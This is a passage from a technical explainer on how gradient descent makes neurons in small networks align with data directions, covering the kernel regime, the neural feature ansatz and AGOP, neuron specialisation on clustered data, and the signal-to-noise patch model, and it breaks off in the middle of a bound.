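# Feature learning under gradient descent: why a network's neurons align with some directions in the data and not others

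## Neurons, features and gradient descent: the background

A neural network is a function made of many simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside this function, called weights, until its outputs match known answers. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in whatever direction lowers the error. Feature learning happens when training aligns the weights with patterns in the data that help the network predict. In a small network trained this way, a few neurons often align with particular directions in the data, while the weights barely reflect other directions. Theorists try to explain the difference by tracking how each neuron's weights change during training.

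Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, informally defines a feature as a representation of data that a model uses to make predictions. For example, two groups of points in the plane may be impossible to separate with a straight line when their coordinates are x and y, but easy to separate when the coordinates are x² + y² and xy. Engineers once chose such coordinates by hand, whereas neural networks learn their own. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the network, data, objective and update rule in this process are all explicit, and that a researcher can record every weight at every step. The process is still difficult to understand because there are so many weights and each one's change depends on all the others.

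### A two-layer network and its loss

An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Its label y is the right answer, here +1 or −1. A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

Each of the m terms is one neuron. Its weight vector w is another list of d numbers, and the inner product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The inner product equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular.

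The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to this number. The most common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; some proofs use a power of it, max(0, z)^q. Without the nonlinearity, the whole sum would reduce to an inner product with a single vector. The sign of the output weight a determines whether an active neuron raises or lowers the output. To simplify the mathematics, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, fix each output weight at plus or minus the same small number and train only the vectors w. The algebra below uses the same setup.

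The sign of f(x) is the network's prediction, and the margin, y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), with the natural logarithm, is the penalty for a margin z. The penalty is about 0.69 for a margin of 0, 0.007 for a margin of 5, and 5 for a margin of −5. Training lowers the average penalty over n examples.

### The gradient step for one neuron

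The gradient of the loss with respect to w points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent subtracts from w the gradient multiplied by a small number η, the learning rate.

School algebra is enough to find the gradient. Change one neuron's weights by a tiny vector Δ. Its inner product with example x_i changes by Δ·x_i. The activation changes by that amount times the slope of σ at the current value, written σ′(w·x_i). The network's output changes by a times as much, and the margin by y_i times that. The loss, finally, falls at the rate g_i = 1/(1 + e^z) as the margin z of example i rises. Multiplying the factors together and averaging over the examples gives the change in the loss, and the vector that multiplies Δ in the result is the gradient. One step of gradient descent is therefore

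w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/n) · Σ_i g_i · y_i · a · σ′(w(t)·x_i) · x_i

The factors multiplying x_i are all scalars, so the step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. The loss derivative g_i is one half when the margin is 0 and about 0.007 when the margin is 5, so examples that the network already fits well contribute little. The sign of y_i·a moves the neuron towards inputs whose label has the same sign as its output weight and away from the others. For a ReLU neuron, the slope σ′ is zero when the neuron's inner product with x_i is negative, so that example has no effect on the neuron at that step.

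For example, suppose a network has one ReLU neuron with w = (0.3, −0.1) and a = 1, and we train it on the single input x = (2, 1) with label +1. The inner product w · x is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 and g is about 0.38. With η = 0.1, one gradient step adds 0.038 × (2, 1) to w, which becomes roughly (0.376, −0.062). The inner product rises to about 0.69, and w is now slightly longer and points slightly more towards x.

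Repeating the step changes nothing in this pattern. After t steps

w(t) = w(0) + c₁(t)·x₁ + c₂(t)·x₂ + … + c_n(t)·x_n

for some numbers c. Cao and colleagues build their analysis on this fact, with inputs that consist of one patch carrying a label-dependent signal and one patch of random noise, so that the weights are always the starting weights plus a multiple of the signal and multiples of the noise vectors. The fact also settles at once which directions cannot grow. If a direction is perpendicular to every training input, the neuron's inner product with it stays exactly where it began. A hundred inputs in 10,000 dimensions leave at least 9,900 dimensions frozen in this way. All of this holds for plain gradient descent; an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, breaks it.

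Which of the directions that can grow actually do so depends on the numbers c, which in turn depend on the weights through σ′ and g. In this literature, the inner product of a neuron's weight vector with a direction v is called a correlation. Taking the inner product of both sides of the gradient step with v gives an equation for how this correlation grows, and most of the theory relies on such equations.

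### Random vectors in many dimensions

Each correlation starts at a random value, because gradient descent usually begins with every entry of w drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ0, the initialisation scale. In high dimensions the result is surprisingly uniform.

Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in size. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can assume that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the inner product equal to the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/d. In the plane, the smaller angle between two random directions is 45 degrees on average. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.01, which puts the vectors within about half a degree of perpendicular.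 Vershynin proves in *High-Dimensional Probability* that the chance that the inner product reaches t is at most 2e^(−t²d/2), which for d = 10,000 and t = 0.05 is less than one in 100,000. The number of vectors that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d.

A neuron's starting correlation with a fixed direction μ therefore follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ0‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. The correlation is small but practically never exactly zero, and it is positive for about half of the neurons. The bounds of Cao and colleagues imply that, among 1,000 neurons, the largest starting correlation lies between 0.5 and 5.2 times σ0‖μ‖ with 99 per cent probability. A few neurons thus start with a correlation a few standard deviations above the mean.

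Near-perpendicularity also keeps the training examples from interfering with each other. If x_i and x_j are almost perpendicular, a gradient descent update along x_i barely changes a neuron's correlation with x_j, so we can analyse the two almost separately. For 100 independent noise vectors in a million dimensions, the same paper's bounds imply that every pairwise cosine is below about 0.016 with 99 per cent probability. Real inputs, unlike these random vectors, need not be nearly perpendicular. Pixel values, for example, are never negative, so two raw photographs usually have a large positive inner product.

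### Order notation

The literature uses a shorthand to drop unimportant constants from bounds of this kind. A quantity is "at most of order n²", written O(n²), if it stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large. It is "at least of order n²", written Ω(n²), if it stays above some fixed positive multiple. If both hold, as for 3n² + 5n, the quantity is of the same order as n², written Θ(n²). The noise vectors above, with standard deviation σ_p in each coordinate, have squared lengths of the same order as σ_p²d.

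A tilde over the symbol means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. For example, the inner product of two noise vectors is at most 2σ_p²√(d·log(4n²/δ)), where δ is the probability that this bound fails. With δ = 0.01, the logarithm grows only from about 15 to about 24 as n grows from 100 examples to 10,000, so one writes that the inner products are at most of order σ_p²√d, ignoring logarithms. A theorem in this notation gives how a threshold scales but not its numerical value, because the notation would hide even a constant factor of 1,000.

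### The kernel regime

The first general theory of how wide networks train covered a case in which the neurons hardly move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks whose layers grow infinitely wide. At each moment, the effect of a gradient step on the network depends on a function K(x, x′), the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′, which measures how much a step taken on example x′ changes the output at x. K generally changes with the weights, but they proved that as the width goes to infinity, K approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training. This makes the network equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that statisticians already understood well.

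A wide network can fit its data while its neurons barely move. Suppose m neurons have output weights of size 1/√m, and each neuron's weight vector moves by about 1/√m. Each neuron then changes the output by about 1/m, and if these m changes have the same sign, they add up to about 1, which is enough to fit a label. With a million neurons, each weight vector moves by only about a thousandth, and the movement needed shrinks further as the width grows.

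For movements this small, the network is well approximated by its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around the starting weights. For the two-layer network above this is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_r a_r · σ′(w_r(0)·x) · x·(w_r − w_r(0))

where f₀ is the network at the start. The quantities σ′(w_r(0)·x)·x act as the features here. The random draw of w_r(0) sets them before training begins, and training only chooses how much of each to use.

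Large width is one of several ways to put a network in the kernel regime, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call lazy training. Their paper, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that practically any differentiable model whose output starts at zero enters this regime if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by at most order 1/α, and their gap from the linearised model's weights is at most order 1/α². In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the starting weights by λ has the same effect as multiplying the output by λ², so large starting weights also produce lazy training.

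To illustrate the contrast, they used a network of three neurons to label 15 points in the plane, then trained a network of 20 neurons on those points. When the starting weights were small, the neurons moved until they pointed in the same directions as the three that had generated the labels. When the starting weights were large, the neurons barely moved. The training loss fell to nearly zero in both cases. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training points, the test error grew with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

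The gap was also wide on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened ResNet (a common image network) reached 91.0 per cent test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7 per cent in linearised form. This comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features, since the linearised ResNet reached only 55.0 per cent on its own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this poor fit to a badly conditioned problem, in which some directions train far more slowly than others. They also cite a linearised network of special design that reached 77.4 per cent. Methods with features fixed in advance did better, at 82.3 and 84.2 per cent, but remained below the ordinary networks.

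Mathematical comparisons isolate the effect of feature learning more clearly. *Demystifying Optimization and Generalization of Deep Learning via Feature Learning Theory* (Han and Huang, 2025) presents a 2022 result by Ba and colleagues, in which the target depends on a random input only through its inner product with one hidden vector. If the first-layer weights keep their random starting values, the prediction error cannot fall noticeably below the error due to the part of the target that no linear function can express. With the smooth activation tanh, one gradient step on those weights is enough to bring the error below that limit.

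Wide networks can learn features too, if the output weights have size 1/m instead of 1/√m. By the same arithmetic, each neuron must then move by an amount that does not shrink with m. Researchers still debate how to define feature learning in general, but Simon and colleagues report agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden neurons' activations on a given input must change from their starting values. They also cite recent evidence that language models are fine-tuned close to the linearised regime, so kernel theory still has some practical relevance.

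In kernel theory, a network's output converges fastest along the principal components of the data with respect to K, the patterns to which the kernel gives most weight. This order, which the kernel fixes before training starts, concerns the output function. The neurons keep nearly the same directions they had at random initialization, so the cosine between any neuron and any direction in the data remains about 1/√d throughout training. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, observe something similar in a related infinite-width theory, where the network's internal representations do not depend on the training target. That theory treats the network as a Gaussian process, a random function with bell-curve statistics. Assuming fixed features therefore rules out any difference between the directions that neurons align with and the ones they ignore.

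Studying that difference requires letting the weights move far from their initial values. At the start, every neuron has a small, random correlation with every direction, and each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the neuron's weights. Which of the many directions in the data grow in the weights, how fast, and under what conditions?

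## What it means for a neuron to align with a feature

Studying how fast a direction grows in a neuron's weights requires a way to measure how much of that direction the weights contain. Researchers use several measures, which can give conflicting results.

### Correlation, alignment and coefficient

Let w be a neuron's weight vector and v a direction in the input space. The correlation w·v grows when w turns towards v, but also when w just gets longer. The alignment, w·v/(‖w‖‖v‖), is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores length. If w is written as its starting value plus multiples of directions in the data, the coefficient of v is the number in front of v, which is the amount of v that training has put into w.

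For example, a ReLU neuron with output weight 1 that starts at w = (0.3, 0.4) has correlation 0.3 and cosine 0.6 with v = (1, 0). If it is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on the single input (0.6, 0.8) with label +1, each step lengthens w without turning it, because the input points the same way as w. After about 1,500 steps, w is (3, 4).

If w starts again from (0.3, 0.4) and we train on the single input (0, 1) with label −1, each step subtracts a little from the second coordinate. After eight steps w is about (0.3, −0.04). Its inner product with the input is now negative, so the ReLU has zero slope there and w stops changing.

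| Training input | Correlation with v | Cosine with v | Coefficient of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), label +1 | 0.3 → 3 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 2.7 |
| (0, 1), label −1 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.6 → 0.99 | 0 → 0 |

Training on (0, 1) aligned the neuron with v by removing almost everything else from its weights, without adding any of v.

Proofs mostly track the correlation, because it enters the activation function and therefore affects the gradient. The coefficient starts at exactly zero, so it separates the effect of training from the alignment due to random initialization. But the coefficient is harder to interpret when the data directions are not perpendicular. If x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.6), a step that adds x₂ to w leaves the coefficient of x₁ at zero but raises the correlation with x₁ by 0.8.

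The cosine between a neuron's weight vector w and a feature v measures how strongly the neuron responds to v relative to noise. Suppose an input contains v plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The feature contributes w·v to the neuron's inner product, and the noise contributes an amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The ratio of w·v to σ‖w‖ is the cosine times ‖v‖/σ, so the length of w cancels. If ‖v‖ = 5σ, a cosine of 0.6 gives a ratio of 3 whether w is (0.3, 0.4) or (3, 4).

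Whether a cosine is large depends on the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is ten times the typical value for a random direction, even though the neuron points 84 degrees away from v. In some analyses, correlation and cosine are equal. For example, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) studies an algorithm that rescales each neuron's weights to length 1 after every step, so the neuron's correlation with a hidden direction of length 1 equals the cosine.

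### Noise, mixtures and shared features

These measures all take v as given, so a high value doesn't show that v is a feature. A neuron can align almost perfectly with the noise in one training example. In 10,000 dimensions, a noise vector ξ with standard deviation σ_p in each coordinate has a length of about 100σ_p. A neuron of length 1 that points along ξ therefore has an inner product of about 100σ_p with ξ, but only about σ_p with the noise in a new example. The neuron has learned ξ by any of the measures above, and this helps it fit the training set. But ξ is not a feature direction, because it carries no information about the labels of other examples. Cao and colleagues therefore keep separate coefficients for the signal and for each noise vector.

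A neuron can also point between several features. If w is an equal mixture of k perpendicular features of the same length, its cosine with each is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.1 for a hundred. Such a neuron may be a poor detector that would improve if training removed the unwanted components, a process theorists call feature purification. But the task may also require the mixture. Suppose the target is the product x₁x₂ and the activation function squares its input. Since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², two neurons pointing along (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute the target exactly, though neither has a cosine above 0.71 with either axis.

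A network can use a feature that no neuron points towards. Suppose we add 0.05v to each of 1,000 independent random unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions, where v is also a unit vector. Each resulting vector w has a cosine of only about 0.05 with v. A pair of ReLU neurons with weights w and −w and output weights +1 and −1 computes w·x, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. If the network averages the outputs of the 1,000 pairs, it computes the inner product of x with the mean of the 1,000 vectors. The random parts largely cancel in that mean but the 0.05v remains, so the mean has a cosine of about 0.85 with v. The network's output therefore depends mainly on v, even though every neuron's weight vector is nearly perpendicular to it.

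### Measures for a whole layer

Cases like this call for measures that combine all the neurons in a layer. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the neurons' weight vectors. The neural feature matrix is WᵀW, the transposed weights times the weights. For a direction v of length 1,

vᵀ(WᵀW)v = (w₁·v)² + (w₂·v)² + … + (w_m·v)²

so the matrix records, for every direction at once, the sum of the squared correlations over all neurons. In the example above this sum is about 5.2 for v and 0.2 for a typical direction.

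The neural feature matrix ignores the output weights, so a neuron counts even if the network makes no use of it. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, instead measures what the output responds to. At each training input one takes the gradient of the output f with respect to the input, multiplies this vector by its own transpose to form a matrix, and averages these matrices over the data:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ

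The number vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of the output along v. In the example, v accounts for about 71 per cent of the total of these squared slopes over a full set of mutually perpendicular directions that includes v, but only 0.26 per cent of the corresponding total for the neural feature matrix.

The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) holds that in trained networks, a layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose, WᵀW, becomes proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), possibly after the AGOP is raised to some power. The AGOP averages, over the training data, the outer product of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. It is useful in practice because computing it requires no access to individual neurons. *How do neural networks learn features from data?* (Radhakrishnan, 2024), a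 talk by one of the researchers who proposed the ansatz, presents the AGOP as a unifying account of feature learning in architectures from convolutional networks to large language models.

### Why the two matrices come to agree

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the agreement by splitting the AGOP into parts. For the two-layer network, let s_i be the list of the numbers a_r·σ′(w_r·x_i), one for each neuron r, which measure how sensitive the output on example i is to each neuron's inner product. The gradient of the output at x_i is then Wᵀs_i, and therefore

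AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the average of s_i s_iᵀ over the examples. If K were the identity matrix, the ansatz would hold trivially. In trained networks K is usually far from the identity, so the agreement depends on how K fits together with the weights.

One test of this used a target that is a sum of products of neighbouring coordinates, such as x₁x₂, and depends on only five coordinates of the input. After training, the cosine between the two matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers, was 0.93. Replacing K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the cosine to 0.53.

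The match arises because the same sensitivities determine both K and the weight updates. Written for all neurons at once, a gradient step changes W by ΔW = (η/n) Σ_i c_i s_i x_iᵀ, where c_i = g_i y_i is the loss derivative times the label. It follows that

ΔWᵀΔW = (η/n)² Σ_ij c_i c_j (s_i·s_j) x_i x_jᵀ

ΔWᵀKΔW = (η/n)² Σ_ij c_i c_j [(1/n) Σ_k (s_i·s_k)(s_k·s_j)] x_i x_jᵀ

The two lines differ only in that the upper one contains the matrix of inner products s_i·s_j, while the lower one contains the square of that matrix, divided by n. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two results tend to be similar. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, at the first instant of training, the cosine between them tends to 1 when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the network has two layers, infinite width and an output that starts at zero, and the target has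 a linear part. In that case the inner products s_i·s_j are all nearly equal, and a constant matrix is proportional to its own square. The agreement is not guaranteed for other data. They also constructed data sets to lower the cosine, and their theory closely predicted by how much it fell.

This argument concerns the change in the weights, whereas the ansatz concerns the full weights, which include the random start. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore also computed the cosine from the weight changes alone. It was consistently higher than the cosine for the full weights in fully connected networks on six image data sets, in a convolutional network and in a GPT language model. The difference was largest early in training and tended to shrink as the changes outgrew the starting weights. With large starting weights, the agreement did not develop. On the target with five relevant coordinates,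 the neural feature matrix stayed close to the identity and the AGOP showed only a trace of those coordinates. Forcing the first layer to take large steps of fixed size restored the agreement at every starting scale they tried.

### Where the correspondence fails

Later work has found cases where the ansatz holds exactly and cases where it clearly fails. It can hold exactly in a linear network, which has layers of weights but no activation functions. With two layers, AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers start balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, gradient descent with very small steps keeps them balanced, so AGOP = (W₁ᵀW₁)². Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with L layers the AGOP equals the Lth power of the neural feature matrix. They also prove that with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the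 relation emerges even from unbalanced starting weights.

They also give a ReLU network that fits its target perfectly but violates the ansatz. The target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the network has one neuron pointing along each axis, so its neural feature matrix is the identity. With inputs spread equally over the four quadrants, its AGOP has eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the two matrices exactly proportional, so the ansatz then holds.

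A different relation follows from what must be true when training stops. With weight decay of strength λ, the gradient of the loss at that point balances the shrinkage, so each neuron of the two-layer network satisfies

λw = (1/n) Σ_i g_i · y_i · a · σ′(w·x_i) · x_i

The term from the random initial weights is gone, so the weights are a sum of training inputs. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) turns this condition into an exact formula for the neural feature matrix as a sum over training examples.

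The AGOP can be far from the weights. In one example, the target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and nearly all inputs are at the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The output there changes only along the first two coordinates, so those two dominate the AGOP. But the network must also fit the rare other inputs, and x₃x₄ requires most of the weight because its coefficient is fifty times larger. The cosine between the AGOP and the neural feature matrix was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the paper's formula. In its raw form, though, that formula correlates poorly with the weights for most of training and becomes accurate only near the end, so it does little to explain how features emerge.

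*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) requires only that the two matrices share their eigenvectors, which is a weaker condition than proportionality. Even this weaker agreement depends on the layer and the scale of the weights. In Nyström's experiments, the total mismatch in the inner layers of deeper networks was small mainly because large contributions from different sources cancelled, so two matrices can look aligned even when the network's internal parts do not match.

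The AGOP has still been useful in practice. A Recursive Feature Machine fits a kernel predictor, computes its AGOP, uses it to stretch the input space along the directions that most affect its predictions, and fits again. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that this method averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy over 120 tabular data sets, compared with 83.7 per cent for the same kernel without the stretching. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method for mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

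### Neurons that specialise

A layer-wide matrix doesn't show how individual neurons are aligned. Two neurons of length 1 have the identity as their neural feature matrix whether they point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) or along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying W from the left by any rotation mixes the neurons but leaves WᵀW unchanged.

This matters when different features are relevant to different inputs. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied clustered data in which each cluster's label depends on a different direction. In their first experiment, each input had 60 coordinates and belonged to one of 25 clusters. In cluster c, coordinate c averaged 1 and every other coordinate averaged 0, so the first 25 coordinates showed which cluster an input came from. The label was a nonlinear function of coordinate 25 + c alone, plus a little noise, and the last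 ten coordinates were irrelevant. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

Their specialisation score for a neuron and a cluster is

S = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / ‖w‖

where μ_c is the cluster's mean and v_c the direction that determines its label, both of length 1. It is the cosine of the angle between w and the plane that contains μ_c and v_c, so any mixture of the two directions scores 1. A neuron counts as specialised if its score for some cluster is at least 0.9. They considered only active neurons, the smallest group that accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total of |a|·‖w‖ over the layer.

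A specialised neuron may also respond to other clusters. One measure of this is its average squared activation on each cluster. A neuron is called monosemantic if its activation is predominantly on its own cluster, and the table counts neurons for which that cluster supplies more than half of the total.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, % of active | Over half of activation on own cluster, % of specialised | Test error |
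|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 0.054 |
| GELU (a smooth ReLU) | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 0.005 |

ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply the results from two weight vectors, and both vectors had to align with the same cluster. To check whether the scores could arise by chance, the researchers randomised each neuron's direction within the cluster coordinates and within the label coordinates, keeping its length in each group the same. None of these randomised neurons reached a score of 0.9 in this experiment.

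Specialisation was therefore far above chance, but most of the active ReLU neurons were not specialised. The definition of the score also allows specialised neurons to respond to many clusters. A neuron that points along v_c alone scores 1, but coordinate 25 + c varies equally in every cluster, so without a bias term the neuron is equally active in all of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 clusters whose directions were not perpendicular, 22 per cent of active ReLU neurons were specialised, and 99.5 per cent of those got more than half of their activation from their own cluster.

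Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that neurons specialise in a simplified version of the problem, with perpendicular clusters, a cubic target function, unlimited data and a ReLU network with very small starting weights. Early in training, every neuron comes arbitrarily close to the plane of a single cluster, and the neuron's random starting direction determines which one. If there are at least K·log(K/η) neurons for K clusters, every cluster gets at least one with probability 1 − η, so 196 neurons are enough for 25 clusters with 99 per cent probability. The theorem covers only the early phase and does not predict how many neurons remain specialised after long training, which may be why every neuron specialises in the theorem but only 16 per cent did in the experiment.

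Recursive Feature Machines, which use one average gradient outer product (AGOP) for all inputs, performed about as well as the networks on data with one or two clusters, but the networks did better as the number of clusters grew. The AGOP of the clustered target is proportional to the sum of the matrices v_c v_cᵀ, where v_c is the relevant direction for cluster c, so it identifies the relevant directions but not which cluster each belongs to. A second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters grows, a neuron-based network needs only polynomially many examples, while a kernel method given the true AGOP fails with any polynomial number. The theorem concerns the best-fitting network under a limit on the size of the weights, and does not show that gradient descent finds it.

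### Movement, alignment and usefulness

Claims about feature learning often conflate three statements: that the weights moved, that a neuron came to align with a feature, and that the feature helps prediction. None of them implies the others. The neuron trained on (0.6, 0.8) at the start of this section became ten times longer without changing its angle to any direction. A neuron may also align with a feature without having moved. Among 100 random neurons in the plane, the closest to any given direction is typically within about two degrees of it before training begins. In high dimensions, a random neuron almost never starts that close to a given direction, so a large cosine is good evidence that the neuron moved.

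The third neuron in the example by Tansley and colleagues points exactly along (1, 1) and contributes nothing to the output. Even among neurons the network does use, alignment predicts accuracy poorly. In the table above, GELU had the largest share of specialised neurons, but its test error was more than four times that of SwiGLU. Another experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the learned structure is useful. They froze a trained ReLU network, grouped the inputs by which neurons contributed to the output, and fitted a separate predictor to each group. These predictors were much more accurate than a single global one, and the best were nearly as accurate as predictors given the true clusters.

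Researchers who study whole networks draw similar distinctions. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that networks can learn features in quite different ways. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, treats a feature's quality, utilisation and intensity as separate properties. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024), a four-layer network learned to classify images of handwritten digits that also contained an encoding of the correct label. When all layers were trained, the network relied on the encodings and generalised poorly, while a network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and generalised better.

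## Signal, noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

To prove that a neuron has aligned with a feature, a theorist must know in advance which directions are features. Most proofs therefore use artificial inputs in which one part determines the label and the rest is random. A widely used example is the patch model of Cao and colleagues, and many later analyses change only one or two of its assumptions.

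### The patch model

Each input consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch is y·μ, where μ is a fixed vector called the signal. The other is a noise vector ξ, which has standard deviation σ_p in every direction perpendicular to μ and no component along μ. This data model imitates images, where only some regions show the object that determines the label.

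The network applies each neuron to both patches and adds the results, as a convolutional network does. With m neurons of each output sign, it computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r [σ(w_r·yμ) + σ(w_r·ξ)] − (1/m) Σ_s [σ(w_s·yμ) + σ(w_s·ξ)]

where r runs over the neurons with positive output weights and s over those with negative ones.

A network can fit a training set of this kind in two ways. If its neurons align with μ, it classifies both the training examples and new ones correctly. It can also fit the noise. When d is larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors are linearly independent, so some weight vector has inner product y_i with every ξ_i, whatever the labels are. A network that uses such weights fits the training set perfectly but does no better than chance on new inputs, which is called noise memorisation. The training loss can be close to zero either way, so the outcome depends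 on which correlations gradient descent increases first.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two patches:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d)

The denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), σ_p√d, is the typical length of the noise vector ξ. As *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) explains, σ_p alone measures the noise in one pixel, while σ_p√d measures the noise in a whole patch. With d = 10,000 and σ_p = 1, the noise has length about 100, so a signal of length 5 gives an SNR of 0.05. Two independent noise vectors have a cosine of about 0.01, like any two random directions in 10,000 dimensions.

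The signal can be easy to detect even when the SNR is low. A neuron that points along μ picks up at most the noise in that one direction, whereas the SNR includes the noise in all 10,000 directions. The total noise affects gradient descent because a step along ξ_i raises the neuron's correlation with ξ_i in proportion to ‖ξ_i‖².

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes a single input, so it doesn't depend on the number of training examples, n. Every example contains the signal μ, but only one contains the noise vector ξ_i. If all activation slopes and loss derivatives were equal, the increase in a neuron's correlation with μ after a gradient step would be n·SNR² times the increase in its correlation with ξ_i. At an SNR of 0.05, this factor is 0.25 for 100 examples and 2.5 for 1,000. The same SNR can therefore favour the noise or the signal depending on n, although the exact threshold also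 depends on the activation function.

The SNR also ignores how often a feature appears. A feature present in a tenth of the examples gets about a tenth of the push it would get if it were in all of them. This matters in multi-view data, where each class has several features and some inputs lack one of them. The SNR doesn't measure how reliably the signal predicts the label either. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, flip each label with a small probability. An example with a flipped label pushes a neuron the wrong way along μ, so if a quarter of the labels were wrong, the net push would be half as strong at the same SNR.

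### What each assumption does

In one gradient step, training example i adds the following vector to a neuron with output sign j:

(η/(nm)) · g_i · j · [σ′(w·y_iμ)·μ + y_i·σ′(w·ξ_i)·ξ_i]

Because the signal and the noise are in separate patches, each is multiplied by its own slope in the gradient, σ′(w·y_iμ) for the signal and σ′(w·ξ_i) for the noise. If the input were the sum y_iμ + ξ_i, as in many other models, a single slope σ′(w·(y_iμ + ξ_i)) would multiply both vectors. A neuron with a large correlation with ξ_i would then also pick up more of μ, and one could not follow signal and noise learning separately. In the patch model, only the loss derivative g_i links the two, and it is nearly the same for all examples early in training.

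The label cancels in the first term because y_i·y_iμ = μ. With only one signal direction, each example either pushes a neuron along jμ or leaves its signal component unchanged. The component along jμ can therefore only grow, and the proof doesn't need to cover two features competing for one neuron.

If the noise is perpendicular to μ, the neuron's correlation with μ changes by exactly the amount of signal that training adds. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) keeps this assumption and the two patches for simplicity. Without the assumption, each noise vector in the weights also changes the correlation with μ slightly. For the numbers above, a noise vector that raises the neuron's correlation with its own example by 1 changes the correlation with μ by about 0.0005. A hundred of them with random signs add up to about 0.005, so the assumption mainly simplifies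 the analysis. Kou and colleagues drop it and still obtain a sharp boundary between benign and harmful overfitting.

The requirement that the dimension far exceed the sample size is much more restrictive. It keeps the noise vectors nearly perpendicular, which limits interference between training examples. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) identifies this as the key role of high dimension in linear models too. It adds that the noise can be stronger in some directions than others, as long as enough directions have similar variances. Most of the variance in images lies in a few directions, so the number of pixels can overstate their useful dimension.

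### How many dimensions the proofs need

Suppose that training has added noise vectors to a neuron, scaled so that a coefficient of 1 on ξ_i raises the correlation with ξ_i by 1. Every other noise vector in the weights also changes that correlation, by about 1/√d times its own coefficient. If these changes had independent random signs, they would mostly cancel and add up to about √(n/d). But the coefficients depend on the same noise vectors, so Cao and colleagues don't rely on cancellation and add up the largest possible sizes instead. Their bound on the total is

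8αn·√(log(4n²/δ)/d)

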